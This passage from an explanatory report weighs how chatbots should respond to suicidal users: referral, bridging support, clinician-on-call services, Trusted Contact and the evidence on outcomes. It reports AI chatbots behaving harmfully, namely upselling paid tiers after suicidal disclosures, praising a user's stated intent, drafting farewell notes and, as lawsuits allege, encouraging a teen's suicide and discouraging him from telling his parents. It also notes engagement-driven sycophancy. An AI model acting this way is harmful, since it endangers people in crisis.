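Defenders of chatbots reply that many users have no human help to lose. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) points out that ChatGPT is free, always available and has no waiting list. Samaritans concedes much of this in *Using AI for emotional support* (2026), which notes that more than half a million people referred for talking therapies on Britain's National Health Service in 2025 never reached the top of the list. But that list is for therapy, and crisis lines don't have waiting lists of months, so the reply is weaker for someone who would otherwise have called one.

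Training could remove this objection if it taught the chatbot to refer users to other people and the company judged success by whether users reached someone. The Irish professional bodies also object in principle, arguing that AI therapy makes artificial relationships seem normal and encourages people to withdraw from real ones. That objection applies much less to a short conversation that ends with the user calling a friend.

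### Repeating one flaw across millions of conversations

A badly trained volunteer endangers only the people who reach that volunteer, but a chatbot's mistakes can affect far more people. If ChatGPT misjudged one in a thousand of the roughly 1.2 million people a week in OpenAI's estimate, it would misjudge about 1,200 people every week, perhaps all for the same reason. The Irish professional bodies fear that systems that spread this quickly will become normal before anyone has worked out the safeguards.

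Supporters of crisis training reply that a company can also correct a flaw for everyone at once, while no crisis line can retrain all its volunteers overnight. This advantage applies only to flaws that the company finds. A user whom the chatbot wrongly treats as safe may stop writing, and the company may never learn what happened.

Chatbots limited to referral can also repeat errors. Most of the chatbots in the Wroclaw Medical University test gave American emergency numbers when they did not know where the user was. A tester can find that mistake in minutes, but a tendency to underestimate the danger when people joke about suicide could go unnoticed for years.

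Better performance would reduce this problem but not remove it, because even a tiny error rate affects many people at this scale. The harm from an error depends on what the chatbot is doing. Asking someone who is in no danger whether they are safe causes only a moment's awkwardness, but if the chatbot wrongly decides that someone is in no danger, that person may not get urgent help. The argument from scale is therefore much stronger against letting chatbots assess risk than against letting them ask questions or stay in the conversation.

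### Owing the user a duty of care

The American Psychological Association points out that licensed clinicians in the United States follow a professional code of ethics, answer to state boards and must report potential harm. A clinician who believes that a patient is about to harm themselves or someone else can break confidentiality and send help. The Irish professional bodies object that an AI therapist has no obligation to alert anyone and no ability to do so. A chatbot might therefore say everything a good counsellor would say and still be unable to send help.

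Better replies from the chatbot would not solve this. But legislators could impose a duty on the company, and the company could build a way to alert a human, so this isn't quite an objection in principle to AI. Such a duty might protect some users while discouraging those who avoid crisis lines for fear of the police from speaking openly.

Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* argues for reducing legal liability instead, as supporters of a safe harbour do. That might make replies less cautious, but it does not address the original complaint.

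A chatbot that gives only a phone number owes the user no duty of care either. The user gets that protection only by reaching a service whose staff owe it. The duty-of-care argument therefore favours whichever approach gets more people to such a service, and that may not be giving a phone number alone.

### Profiting from the conversation

The American Psychological Association says that companies often engineer language models for maximum engagement, and compares this to the endless scroll of social media. In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, Frances (2025), an emeritus professor of psychiatry at Duke University, argues that a safe ChatGPT would have to be less engaging and less sycophantic, which would make it much less profitable. If so, asking OpenAI to train ChatGPT for longer and warmer crisis conversations is asking for more of what already suits its business.

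The starkest example comes from companion apps, which their makers sell as friends or partners. *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth* reports that the app Replika suggested a paid upgrade after testers expressed suicidal thoughts, and that a character on another app, CHAI, suggested a paid tier for discussing those thoughts further. This is alarming, but it is not evidence that ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini does the same.

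Companies can answer that they also lose money and reputation when users are harmed. Frances partly agrees, and thinks OpenAI is vulnerable to lawsuits and shaming in the press. But these pressures work mainly after a death becomes public, and they do little for a user who comes back every night for a year and never tells anyone else.

A conflict of interest won't disappear as models improve, because a more capable model will be better at whatever its maker rewards. Outside scrutiny can reduce the conflict. The Jed Foundation, a US nonprofit that works to prevent suicide among young people, proposes in its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* that companies publish how often users connected to 988 or created safety plans, and that independent auditors check the companies' safety. Publishing those figures would give a company some reason to refer users.

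### Inviting people to rely on it

Displacement can happen within a single night, but critics also worry that someone whom a chatbot has helped through one crisis may go straight back to it in the next, before trying a friend. Samaritans adds that if a company suddenly withdraws a chatbot, people who have grown attached to it could suffer, possibly in large numbers.

Governments and insurers might come to rely on chatbots too. The American Psychological Association calls it "an abdication of our responsibility" to put unregulated consumer chatbots ahead of investment in human care. Referral also has problems. Margaret Meagher of Crisis Text Line said at the IASP event that AI tools already send people to crisis services without coordinating with them or paying for the extra work. Limiting chatbots to referral would be a poor answer in countries without an adequate health service to refer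 people to, where a speaker from the Mariwala Health Initiative said at the same event that referral has limited value.

The obvious reply is that people already rely on chatbots uninvited, and a company can improve how its chatbot handles a crisis without advertising it as a crisis service. Such improvements would make relying on chatbots safer, but probably also more common. Whether that is good on balance depends on what people would otherwise have done. It may help someone who would have told nobody but leave someone who would have phoned a sister worse off. Either way, a government could still cite an excellent chatbot as a reason to cut a crisis line's budget.

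### Bridges rather than therapists

Ursula Whiteside is a clinical psychologist who runs the suicide-prevention nonprofit Now Matters Now and has experienced suicidal thoughts herself. In an interview with Frances, she says that chatbots should act less like therapists and "more like bridges." She wants strict limits, including reminding users every time that they are talking to a machine, but the role she describes goes well beyond giving out a hotline number.

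Her chatbot would do some triage and then provide bridging support. It would first work out whether the user was planning to act that day or had thoughts that came and went. In an acute crisis, it would offer to help the person through the next ten minutes, connect them with 988, and suggest ways to lower their stress while they were on the line. If a user asked it to play a therapist, it would decline and help them work out whom they could talk to instead.

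Others who favour this limit still accept some forms of crisis support from chatbots. Samaritans suggests that people use AI for grounding exercises or to prepare what to say to someone they trust, but insists that it can't replace a real conversation. Zuromski and colleagues call crisis resources a bare minimum and cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis. None reported using a crisis line, although the chatbots had referred them, and some found the referral distressing. The Jed Foundation opposes offering emotionally responsive chatbots to anyone under 18, but criticises platforms that respond to signs of danger in young people by "abandoning or shutting them out".

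So the strict position, that a chatbot should say it cannot help and then stop, has fewer supporters than the tone of the public warnings suggests. Most of the remaining disagreement is about risk assessment, safety planning and how long the chatbot should stay in the conversation.

On risk assessment, suicide.ca objects that general-purpose chatbots are not trained to assess suicide danger, while Whiteside wants the response to match the urgency. The two views are fairly close, because a chatbot could use signs of danger to make its response more urgent without ever using their absence to withhold a referral. Whiteside's proposal allows for this, since her chatbot would always encourage human contact, and would do so more strongly as distress rose. The main dispute is over whether a chatbot should be allowed to decide that someone does not need immediate human help.

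Supporters of this limit disagree about safety planning. The Jed Foundation wants chatbots to walk a young person through a plan during the crisis, and Whiteside's coalition of clinicians, researchers and people with lived experience has urged AI companies to draw on safety planning. suicide.ca leaves this work to its counsellors, who tailor safety measures to each person and help put them in place. A chatbot doing this work would have to raise access to dangerous means, the subject on which its other rules are strictest. A cautious company might leave that step out, but the plan would then lack one of its most important parts.

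The hardest disagreement is over how long a chatbot should stay involved with a person in crisis. The American Psychological Association wants developers to limit a chatbot's memory and prompt users to take breaks, so that nobody thinks they have a continuing relationship with it. The Jed Foundation wants the system to check on the person 24 to 72 hours later, which it can't do if it has kept no record of them. Each proposal addresses a real danger, and a company would have to decide which danger matters more for a given user.

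Pichowicz's script includes no further step for a user who refuses both to call 988 and to contact anyone they know. Whiteside would have the chatbot keep steering the person towards human contact, but she does not say when it should give up. Zuromski and colleagues report that asking what is stopping someone from getting help, and addressing that obstacle, has shown promise outside chatbots. They found no test of whether a chatbot can do this effectively.

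## The case for purpose-built systems with clinicians on call

A third view holds that crisis work belongs in services with the staff and procedures for it. In this design, usually called clinician in the loop, software detects signs that someone may be in danger and alerts a clinician, who contacts the person and judges how urgent the case is. The main appeal is that a clinician can call a user who refuses to call anyone, whereas a chatbot can only ask again.

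The service does much of its preparation for a crisis when users join. It asks about suicidal thoughts, gets their consent for a clinician to contact them, and records a phone number and an emergency contact. A general-purpose chatbot usually has neither this information nor this consent. Someone who tells Gemini that they want to die could be anywhere in the world, and nobody has agreed with them beforehand what should happen next.

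Supporters argue that with a clinician on call, the software can flag cases for review without ever having to decide that someone is safe. The arrangement also puts someone with a duty of care in charge. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, if language models are meant as therapy, the human in the loop should be a licensed clinician who is responsible for prescribing them.

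Some people who build mental-health chatbots agree. Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist, is first author of the trial of Therabot, a purpose-built chatbot whose users reported fewer symptoms. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), he says that no generative AI "is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". During the trial, staff had to be ready to step in, possibly right away, if a participant mentioned suicide or Therabot gave a bad reply.

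### People use other chatbots anyway

Purpose-built services can protect only the people who use them. Ateev Mehrotra, a doctor and professor at Brown University quoted in The Standard, believes that far more Americans now turn to chatbots than to mental-health specialists for guidance. In August 2026, Therabot was still open only to research participants (Hughes, 2026, *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?*), while anyone could download apps that call themselves AI therapists. Some commercial mental-health chatbots offer immediate contact with a professional, but usually for a fee, according to the review *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*. So people with no money and nobody to talk to are among the least likely to have a clinician on call.

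In *A Conditional Companion* (2026), people with mental-health disorders who use language models said that banning this use completely would cut off an important source of support, but they also wanted clear routes to human help. One thought it would be useful if ChatGPT could tell their therapist what they were thinking. These users seem to want clinicians connected to the chatbot they already have rather than a new app.

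If ChatGPT only sent people in danger to a purpose-built service, as supporters can suggest, it would still have to persuade them to go, and Nepal and colleagues found that most chatbots are poor at finding out why someone refuses. The third view therefore still requires general-purpose chatbots to provide at least some bridging support.

Marketing a chatbot for mental health doesn't make it safe either. In the Wroclaw test of 29 chatbots, researchers sent each one a series of increasingly serious messages based on the C-SSRS. Twenty-four were meant for mental-health care and five were general-purpose, according to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026). The researchers rated none of them adequate, 14 inadequate and 15 marginal, meaning that the response fell short but probably did not increase the danger. In reply to "I think I will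 do it", one chatbot praised the user's determination and asked about their plans. Even after the researchers supplied a location, just over half of the apps gave the right emergency number, according to Wroclaw Medical University.

The study dates from August 2025, and chatbots have improved since then. Axios' *Study* (2026) covers a newer evaluation by Transluce, which simulated more than 50,000 conversations and found leading models far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly. Most would still help with requests such as writing a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent. The Wroclaw researchers also judged only what the chatbots wrote. Their results are a good reason not to trust an app just because of its label, but they are little evidence of how well a service works when a clinician responds.

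The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* favours clinically designed chatbots over these 29. One of its main examples is a version of GPT-4 that researchers adapted to an established model of crisis intervention. The researchers assessed it themselves on six measures, including ease of use and overall satisfaction, and it did well on all of them. But the Wroclaw team tested other people's products, using messages about imminent suicide. The gap between the two kinds of chatbot may be real, but some of it is probably due to the different tests.

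### How one such service works

*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) is the fullest account of a clinician-in-the-loop service. It reports on a study of Sona, an AI chatbot for psychological well-being that people can talk to or text. The participants were American adults from online research panels. Phase 1, in April 2026, used a questionnaire to find people at risk. Phase 2, in July, added a check of what people told the chatbot and included only people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety.

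Suppose the user who lost a job and feels like a burden had joined in phase 2. The app would first give them the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. Its ninth question is how often in the past two weeks they have had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Any answer above "not at all" triggers an alert. The questions and scoring are fixed, so the chatbot has no part in this step. The user immediately gets a message that someone from the team will be in touch, with the details of 988 for the meantime.

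Sona had a second way to detect risk if the user answered "not at all" but later said something worrying to the chatbot. Its instructions were to ask directly about safety when several indirect signs appeared together, such as hopelessness and giving possessions away. A classifier then checked the whole transcript of each conversation. It could use summaries of earlier conversations, but could raise an alert only if the latest one contained evidence of danger. Because the classifier ran only after the conversation ended, its alerts could not bring in a clinician while the user was still talking.

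Even this purpose-built service used a general-purpose model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, to spot danger in conversations. It differed from a general-purpose chatbot in what happened after the model spotted danger.

The alert went to a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The first clinician to take the case marked it with an "eyes" emoji so nobody else would duplicate the work, then phoned the user. In phase 2 the clinician could also send a text message. If the user didn't answer, the clinician emailed crisis resources and tried up to three more times over the next three days.

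On the call, the clinician went through the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ), which begin with four questions about recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts. If the user answered yes to any of these, the clinician asked a fifth question, about whether they were having thoughts of killing themselves right now. The clinician also carried out a short safety assessment with these users and, if needed, wrote a safety plan with them.

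A yes to the fifth question started the emergency procedure. The clinician tried to keep the user on the phone while a colleague rang the emergency contact. The team could arrange transport to a hospital, and if they could not confirm that the user was safe, they could ask local services for a welfare check, a visit often made by a police officer. This is full crisis intervention on the levels set out earlier, with a human making the judgements.

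### Whom the clinicians reached

In phase 2, 172 of the 650 participants triggered 284 alerts over 30 days. Of these alerts, 234 came from the questionnaire and 50 came from conversations. A service that waited for people to bring up suicide themselves might have missed many of those participants.

Glasner and colleagues could work out the response time for only 91 of the 284 alerts. For those 91, clinicians first attempted contact after 11.5 minutes on average and 58 minutes at most, but the average may not be typical of all the alerts.

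The clinicians reached 73 of the 172 people, or 42.4 per cent. In phase 1, when they relied on phone calls and emails, they had reached 25 of 81, or 31 per cent. Text messages probably explain part of the improvement, since they accounted for 28 of the 98 successful contacts in phase 2. The two groups of participants also differed, however.

Only 53 people completed at least one ASQ, for a total of 71 completed screens. Of those screens, 30 were negative, 40 showed suicidal thoughts or a past attempt but no current thoughts of suicide, and one showed current thoughts. Fifteen people finished a safety plan, fewer than one in ten of those who had triggered an alert. Some of the others didn't need one, and the clinicians never learned whether the 99 people they couldn't reach did.

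The participant who reported current suicidal thoughts had already triggered an alert on joining, and had not responded to calls, emails or texts. A month later they triggered another alert and again did not answer calls, but replied to a text. They described a concrete plan and declined to make a safety plan. The clinician could not reach the emergency contact, so asked the county crisis service for help. The service worked with local police, who visited the participant. The participant denied intending to die, received information about local services and stayed at home.

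This case supports the design because a clinician recognised the danger and sent somebody. It also shows how much the design depends on the user answering the phone. Having an emergency contact is one of the main advantages of a purpose-built service, but in this case the contact could not be reached.

Of the 99 people whom clinicians never reached in phase 2, 55 returned to the chatbot, Sona, after the day of their first alert and had 546 more conversations in total. During those conversations, the chatbot was the only part of the service in touch with them. Having clinicians on call therefore doesn't remove the need to train the chatbot in what to say to somebody who may be suicidal. Glasner and colleagues suggest testing whether the chatbot could prompt or screen the people whom clinicians can't reach.

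Every participant in the study got the same service. Without a comparison group, the study can show that alerts arrive and clinicians call, but not that anyone was safer as a result. At least one author is affiliated with a company, Digital Therapeutics, and the authors were evaluating the app's own safety procedures. Participants had to be employed or insured to join phase 1, and 60 per cent of those clinicians reached in phase 2 already had mental-health support. People without a job, insurance or a therapist may need the service more and be harder to reach.

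Clinician cover was limited too. In phase 1 the team gave the questionnaire only on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 7.30 p.m., Eastern Time, so that a clinician could respond. In phase 2 it had clinicians day and night from Monday to Friday, but not at weekends. A company can't schedule disclosures of suicidal thoughts as it can a questionnaire, and eight of the 50 alerts from conversations came at a weekend.

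Glasner and colleagues also tested the classifier on outside conversations that clinical experts had labelled. It caught all 58 that showed active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged two of the 309 that showed no sign of danger. This is a very good result, but the comparison left out the ambiguous conversations, where a classifier is most likely to make mistakes.

### Other ways to involve a human

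In the Therabot trial, staff read the chatbot's replies after it sent them and, according to The Mental Elf, contacted participants to correct any that were inappropriate. This worked when 106 people had access to Therabot, but it would be harder in a large service. A correction may also come too late for someone in acute danger.

A clinician could instead approve each reply before the user sees it. Some hospitals already use AI to draft answers to patients' messages, mostly about ordinary medical matters. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. In practice, few clinicians used the feature, and they nearly always had to edit a draft before sending it. The drafts tended to be longer than clinicians' own messages and did not consistently save time. A patient asking about a prescription can wait for an edited answer, but long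 pauses could frighten someone who has just said they want to die.

The AI can also stay in the background while a human counsellor runs the conversation. Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026), in *From "Help" to Helpful*, favour tools of this kind because they think current language models lack the judgement to counsel anyone alone. CARE, one such tool, suggests replies to counsellors in real time. Its developers trained separate models for Hebrew and Arabic on real crisis conversations that professional counsellors had rated highly. *CARE* (2026) reports that the suggestions were closer to good counsellors' replies than those of models without this training. That comparison doesn't show whether people in crisis would do better.

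Human approval can become a formality. *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, which concerns online therapy, warns that clinicians may come to accept the AI's suggestions without enough thought and gradually lose the ability to write their own. Managers may also use any time saved to give each therapist more patients. A tired counsellor with six open chats could approve whatever the model writes.

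Human response is quickest in a service where a person is already present. Supportiv runs anonymous group chats for up to five people with similar problems, with a trained moderator in each chat. Its AI model scans the chat for signs of suicidal thoughts and alerts the moderator, who asks the person directly whether they want to kill themselves right now. If they say yes or can't confirm that they are safe, their screen switches to a list of crisis services they can contact with one click.

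*Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (2026) analysed about 450,000 visits to Supportiv, a peer support service, in 2024. Moderators followed up an average of 71 seconds after an alert, and referred 5,472 users with active suicidal thoughts to crisis care. The moderators are trained and supervised but aren't clinicians, which suggests a service may not need a psychologist for every first response. All the authors are current or former employees of Supportiv.

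Supportiv responds this quickly, but its users are anonymous, so nobody can follow up by phoning them the next day, contacting their family or sending help to their home. But that anonymity may make someone who fears a visit from the police willing to speak there.

### Trusted Contact

Developers can add parts of this design to a general-purpose chatbot. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) tested a safety layer, software that its developers can attach to different general-purpose models. The layer significantly reduced the number of conversations in which a model failed to respond adequately to signs of a crisis. But such software can't provide a person to answer the alert.

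OpenAI went further in May 2026 by launching Trusted Contact, which it describes in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). In the settings, an adult user can name one other adult, who has a week to accept. If an automated system later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, and OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asking them to check in. The message includes no details or transcripts of the chat.

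This gives ChatGPT advance consent, a contact and human review, which supporters of purpose-built services say general-purpose chatbots lack. But the reviewers don't speak to the user, and the contact may be a frightened flatmate with no training. OpenAI includes a link to expert guidance for the contact.

The feature also helps only people who know about it. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026) reports that neither its reporter, Rhitu Chatterjee, nor several other users had ever seen ChatGPT mention it. When a colleague opened a new account, the app let her choose a voice but did not mention a trusted contact. She asked ChatGPT about the feature by voice, and it suggested that she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work with voice, and that in text conversations ChatGPT "may" suggest it to users in distress. The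 company described adoption as good but gave no figures.

Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who wants chatbots to act as bridges, ran focus groups with people who had experienced suicidal thoughts. They liked the idea of choosing someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins would ideally offer the feature to everyone before any emergency. OpenAI could do this fairly easily by adding a screen when people sign up. But Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention clinic in Alabama, expects that people who feel like a burden may be reluctant to sign up, and some people have nobody to ask.

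### Could ChatGPT have clinicians on call?

The calculation below shows how many clinicians it might take to give ChatGPT a service like Sona's. It uses the figures from October 2025 of 800 million weekly users, 0.15 per cent of whom show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Everything else is an assumption:

- a detector finds 95 per cent of the people in danger (its sensitivity)
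- it correctly ignores 99 per cent of everyone else (its specificity)
- a clinician spends 30 minutes on each person it flags
- a full-time clinician spends 40 hours a week on this work and nothing else.

Of the 800 million users, 1.2 million are in danger, and the detector finds 1.14 million of them. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 798.8 million, or about 8 million people. That makes about 9.1 million people flagged a week, of whom only one in eight is in danger. At half an hour each, they need about 4.6 million hours of work a week, which would take roughly 114,000 full-time clinicians.

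The false alarms outnumber the correct detections because so few users are in danger. Wrongly flagging even a small share of the hundreds of millions who are not in danger produces more cases than correctly flagging most of the 1.2 million who are.

MPR News' *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now* (2025) cites estimates of one mental-health clinician for every 340 people in the United States. This implies about a million clinicians, so OpenAI would need the equivalent of one in nine. ChatGPT has users worldwide, so the company could also hire abroad, but many countries have fewer clinicians to spare. The clinicians it hired would also have less time for their existing patients.

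The result depends heavily on the assumptions. A clinician might need only five minutes to find out that a novelist was researching a plot. If every false alarm took five minutes and every true case took 30, the total would fall to about 31,000 clinicians. Even a perfect detector would require 15,000, which is still a very large crisis service.

The detector's specificity matters most, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what it would be. Most people use ChatGPT for things like recipes and code, so a good detector should be right about far more than 99 per cent of ordinary conversations. But people have many conversations, and a detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would flag about 1 per cent of users who had ten in a week.

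Sona's classifier can't settle the matter because its test on 309 safe conversations was consistent with a specificity anywhere from 97.7 to 99.8 per cent. At one conversation per user per week, there would be between 1.6 million and 18 million false alarms a week.

OpenAI could reduce the workload by making the detector stricter or by calling only people who agree. The table compares the original example with three alternatives, and all the rates are invented for illustration. In the second row, a stricter threshold raises specificity to 99.9 per cent but lowers sensitivity to 80 per cent. In the third, 5 per cent of users have agreed in advance to receive a call, and they are in danger as often as everyone else. In the last, ChatGPT asks each flagged user whether they want a call, and one in five of those in danger and one in fifty of the rest say yes.

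| Design | People to call each week | Share in danger | People in danger who get no call | Full-time clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call everyone the detector flags | 9.1 million | 12% | 60,000 | 114,000 |
| Use a stricter threshold | 1.8 million | 55% | 240,000 | 22,000 |
| Call only users who agreed in advance | 456,000 | 12% | 1.14 million | 5,700 |
| Ask flagged users first | 388,000 | 59% | 972,000 | 4,800 |

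The stricter threshold cuts the number of clinicians by four-fifths, but four times as many people in danger go unnoticed. It would probably miss mostly people who hint or joke about suicide, while still finding those who say it plainly.

Asking for consent makes the service a more conceivable size, but it leaves out most of the people in danger. Asking at the time would also favour people who are willing to accept help, and those with the most severe symptoms are often the least willing. Some people wouldn't answer the phone under any design. If clinicians reached 42 per cent of the people they called, as in Sona, even the first design would reach only about 480,000 of the 1.2 million.

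### Privacy and unwanted rescue

A company could also save clinicians' time by having trained reviewers read the flagged conversations first, as OpenAI does for Trusted Contact. If each review took three minutes, about 11,400 reviewers could check the conversations of all 9.1 million people flagged each week in the example. But strangers would then read the private conversations of 8 million people a week who were in no danger. Many of these conversations would be about grief, illness or an unhappy marriage, which are the subjects a detector is most likely to flag wrongly.

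Clinicians' calls can be unwelcome too. Glasner and colleagues arranged interviews with seven phase 2 participants who had triggered alerts. They generally appreciated hearing from a real person, and one said it showed that "people were concerned about me". But several were surprised by the call, including some who remembered the notice that it might happen. One was uneasy about giving emergency contact numbers to a stranger on the phone. Another wanted a sign-up page, separate from the terms of service, saying that the team might call. These seven had agreed to be interviewed, so their views can't be taken to represent those of the 99 people who never responded, some of whom may have been avoiding the clinicians.

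The most serious intervention is a police visit, and Sona's 365 alerts over both phases led to one. One case is far too few to give a reliable rate, but if the same proportion held for the 9.1 million people in the example, police would make about 25,000 visits a week. Some of these visits would save lives, but others would frighten people who had said something in private that they did not mean, and discourage them from saying it again.

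People may hide their thoughts to avoid a call. Participants in the Sona study knew before they answered the questionnaire that some answers could bring one, and Glasner and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led some to underreport suicidal thoughts. Users can also avoid a call by switching to a chatbot with no clinicians behind it, and one company's strict escalation policy could lead some of the most frightened users to do so.

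Glasner and colleagues suggest reserving direct calls for the most serious disclosures and involving a user's own therapist where there is one. This would reduce unwanted calls and clinicians' workload. But something has to decide which disclosures are serious before a clinician sees them, and in a service with millions of users it would almost certainly be software. The designers would then be relying on an AI system to judge that some people can wait, even though they brought in clinicians to make that judgement.

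## Do people in crisis gain or lose by talking to chatbots?

Each of the three positions depends on a claim about what happens to people after they confide in a chatbot. The best evidence should be the great many real conversations people have had, but the companies hold the transcripts, and hardly anybody has tracked how the users fared afterward.

### How many people turn to chatbots

The best-known figure is OpenAI's estimate of 1.2 million people a week. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains the method. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what conversations about suicide and self-harm look like, then used an automated system to flag the ones that fit. The estimate is based on the 0.15 per cent of weekly users whose conversations were flagged. OpenAI also found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts in 0.05 per cent of all messages.

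OpenAI warns that these figures may change materially as its methods improve. Catching enough real cases means accepting some false alarms. If the system wrongly flagged only one in a thousand of the users who were in no danger, those mistakes would make up two-thirds of the 0.15 per cent. OpenAI doesn't say how far it corrected for this. But the 0.15 per cent also leaves out everyone who only hinted. The true number could be well above or below 1.2 million.

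In August 2026 NPR gave a higher figure, over 1.35 million a week, by applying the same 0.15 per cent to a larger user count of 900 million.

Neither figure shows that chatbots make people suicidal. Ajmani and colleagues cite official statistics showing that 12.8 million American adults, about one in twenty, seriously considered suicide in 2023. Any service with 800 million users will have many who are suicidal.

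Surveys of how many people use chatbots for their mental health, whether or not they are in crisis, are hard to reconcile. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 13 to 17 million American adults, or about 5 or 6 per cent, use general-purpose chatbots for mental health. Among people aged 18 to 21 the figure is 22 per cent. NPR mentions a study in *JAMA Pediatrics* that found a similar rate, up to one in five, among teenagers and young adults. It also cites a Bipartisan Policy Center survey in which three in ten adults used digital tools for their mental health. The studies cited in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* found rates from roughly 25 to 50 per cent.

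Much of the spread comes from differences in whom the researchers asked and what they counted. The Bipartisan Policy Center counted other digital tools as well as chatbots, and some of the highest figures come from people who already used chatbots. All these surveys also grouped people who wanted advice about exam nerves with people who wanted to die. They show that this use is common, especially among the young, but not how many people use chatbots in a crisis.

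### What people in crisis say happened

The survey by Ajmani and colleagues is one of the few to ask people about an actual crisis. In May and June 2025, the researchers recruited 53 American adults through the website and newsletter of the nonprofit Mental Health America. All had used a chatbot during a mental-health crisis, and each wrote about the most memorable occasion. About two-thirds had used ChatGPT.

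The most common trigger, in 40 per cent of cases, was trouble with another person, such as a partner's infidelity or a family row. This helps to explain why people didn't call someone they knew. One person wrote that their only support was a boyfriend, and "It was him I was having problems with". About a third said they had nobody to turn to at that moment, including some who had a regular therapist. A third feared being judged, and a quarter didn't want to burden anyone.

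Once in the conversation, 44 per cent mainly wanted to vent, 19 per cent wanted advice, for example on how to word a difficult message to a friend, and 11 per cent wanted facts about their symptoms. According to Kaveladze and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the survey, most respondents wanted all the help they could get, including outside referrals, and worried less about being harmed.

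The main result is that 60 per cent took what the researchers call an evidence-based positive action afterwards. This breaks down as follows:

- 22 per cent used a coping technique that the chatbot had suggested
- 20 per cent sought professional care
- 18 per cent talked to a friend, relative or other peer.

A further 16 per cent went to sleep. Ajmani and colleagues treat this as a sign that the danger had eased. That seems too optimistic, since one of these people gave up in frustration because the chatbot kept telling them to call a helpline. Nobody reported contacting a helpline.

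So 38 per cent turned to another person, which is the outcome supporters of all three positions want. Some may well have done so anyway. One respondent, who already had a regular therapist, called the chatbot "a life-saving bridge" because it had calmed them enough to phone that therapist in the morning.

The sample probably makes chatbots look better than they are. Readers of a mental-health newsletter are already looking for help, and 79 per cent of the respondents were satisfied with the conversation they described. People who had been discouraged from using chatbots by their experience with one would be less likely to volunteer, and people who had died could not take part. The researchers did not ask for transcripts, to protect people's privacy, so they relied on what respondents remembered of the replies.

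Only four of the 53 said they were actively suicidal when they turned to the chatbot, so the survey can't show what happens to suicidal users. It is still useful evidence about why distressed people choose chatbots and what they hope to get from them.

### Following people over time

A one-off survey can't separate the effects of using a chatbot from existing differences between people who use one and people who don't. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies that come closer to doing so.

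The first study surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Those with more anxiety and depression at the start were more likely to depend on chatbots later, apparently as an escape. Dependence at the start did not predict later anxiety or depression. If that is right, the known link between heavy chatbot use and poor mental health is partly due to unhappy teenagers turning to chatbots. But these results are averages over thousands of young people, so a few could still have been seriously harmed.

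The second was a trial that randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot in different ways. The assignment made no significant difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier or otherwise worse off, and more dependent on it. Heavier use may have caused this, or the people who used it most may have been likely to have a worse month anyway. The trial can't settle which, because nobody was randomly assigned to use the chatbot more.

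Neither study followed people after they told a chatbot that they wanted to die. There appears to be no published study that has.

### Deaths and lawsuits

The best-known case is that of Adam Raine, who died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, advised him on methods and discouraged him from telling them how he felt. OpenAI called his death tragic in its court filing but denied responsibility, according to Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*.

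No court has tested these allegations at trial. On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate the Raines' case with others against OpenAI so that they can share evidence and settle common legal questions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 and reported that they would be on hold until a trial judge was assigned. By mid-October, there was no public sign of a trial date or ruling in their case.

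*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 new complaints filed on 13 and 14 October alone. Eight came from state attorneys general, who accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. The harms they allege include promoting suicide, assisting with it and failing to discourage it. Florida had brought a similar suit in June. Four of the private complaints came from Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that also represents the Raines, and one of those four concerns the death of a 15-year-old.

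Google has been sued as well as OpenAI. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports on a North Carolina couple who say that Gemini, which their 13-year-old daughter used on a school-issued laptop, drew her into a dangerous obsession and towards suicide.

Legal complaints are weak evidence about whether a chatbot caused harm, because lawyers choose the passages that help their client and readers rarely see the rest of the conversation. The coordinated cases may eventually make more of the record public. But a verdict would decide only whether a company is liable for a particular person's injury or death, not whether chatbots help or harm suicidal people overall.

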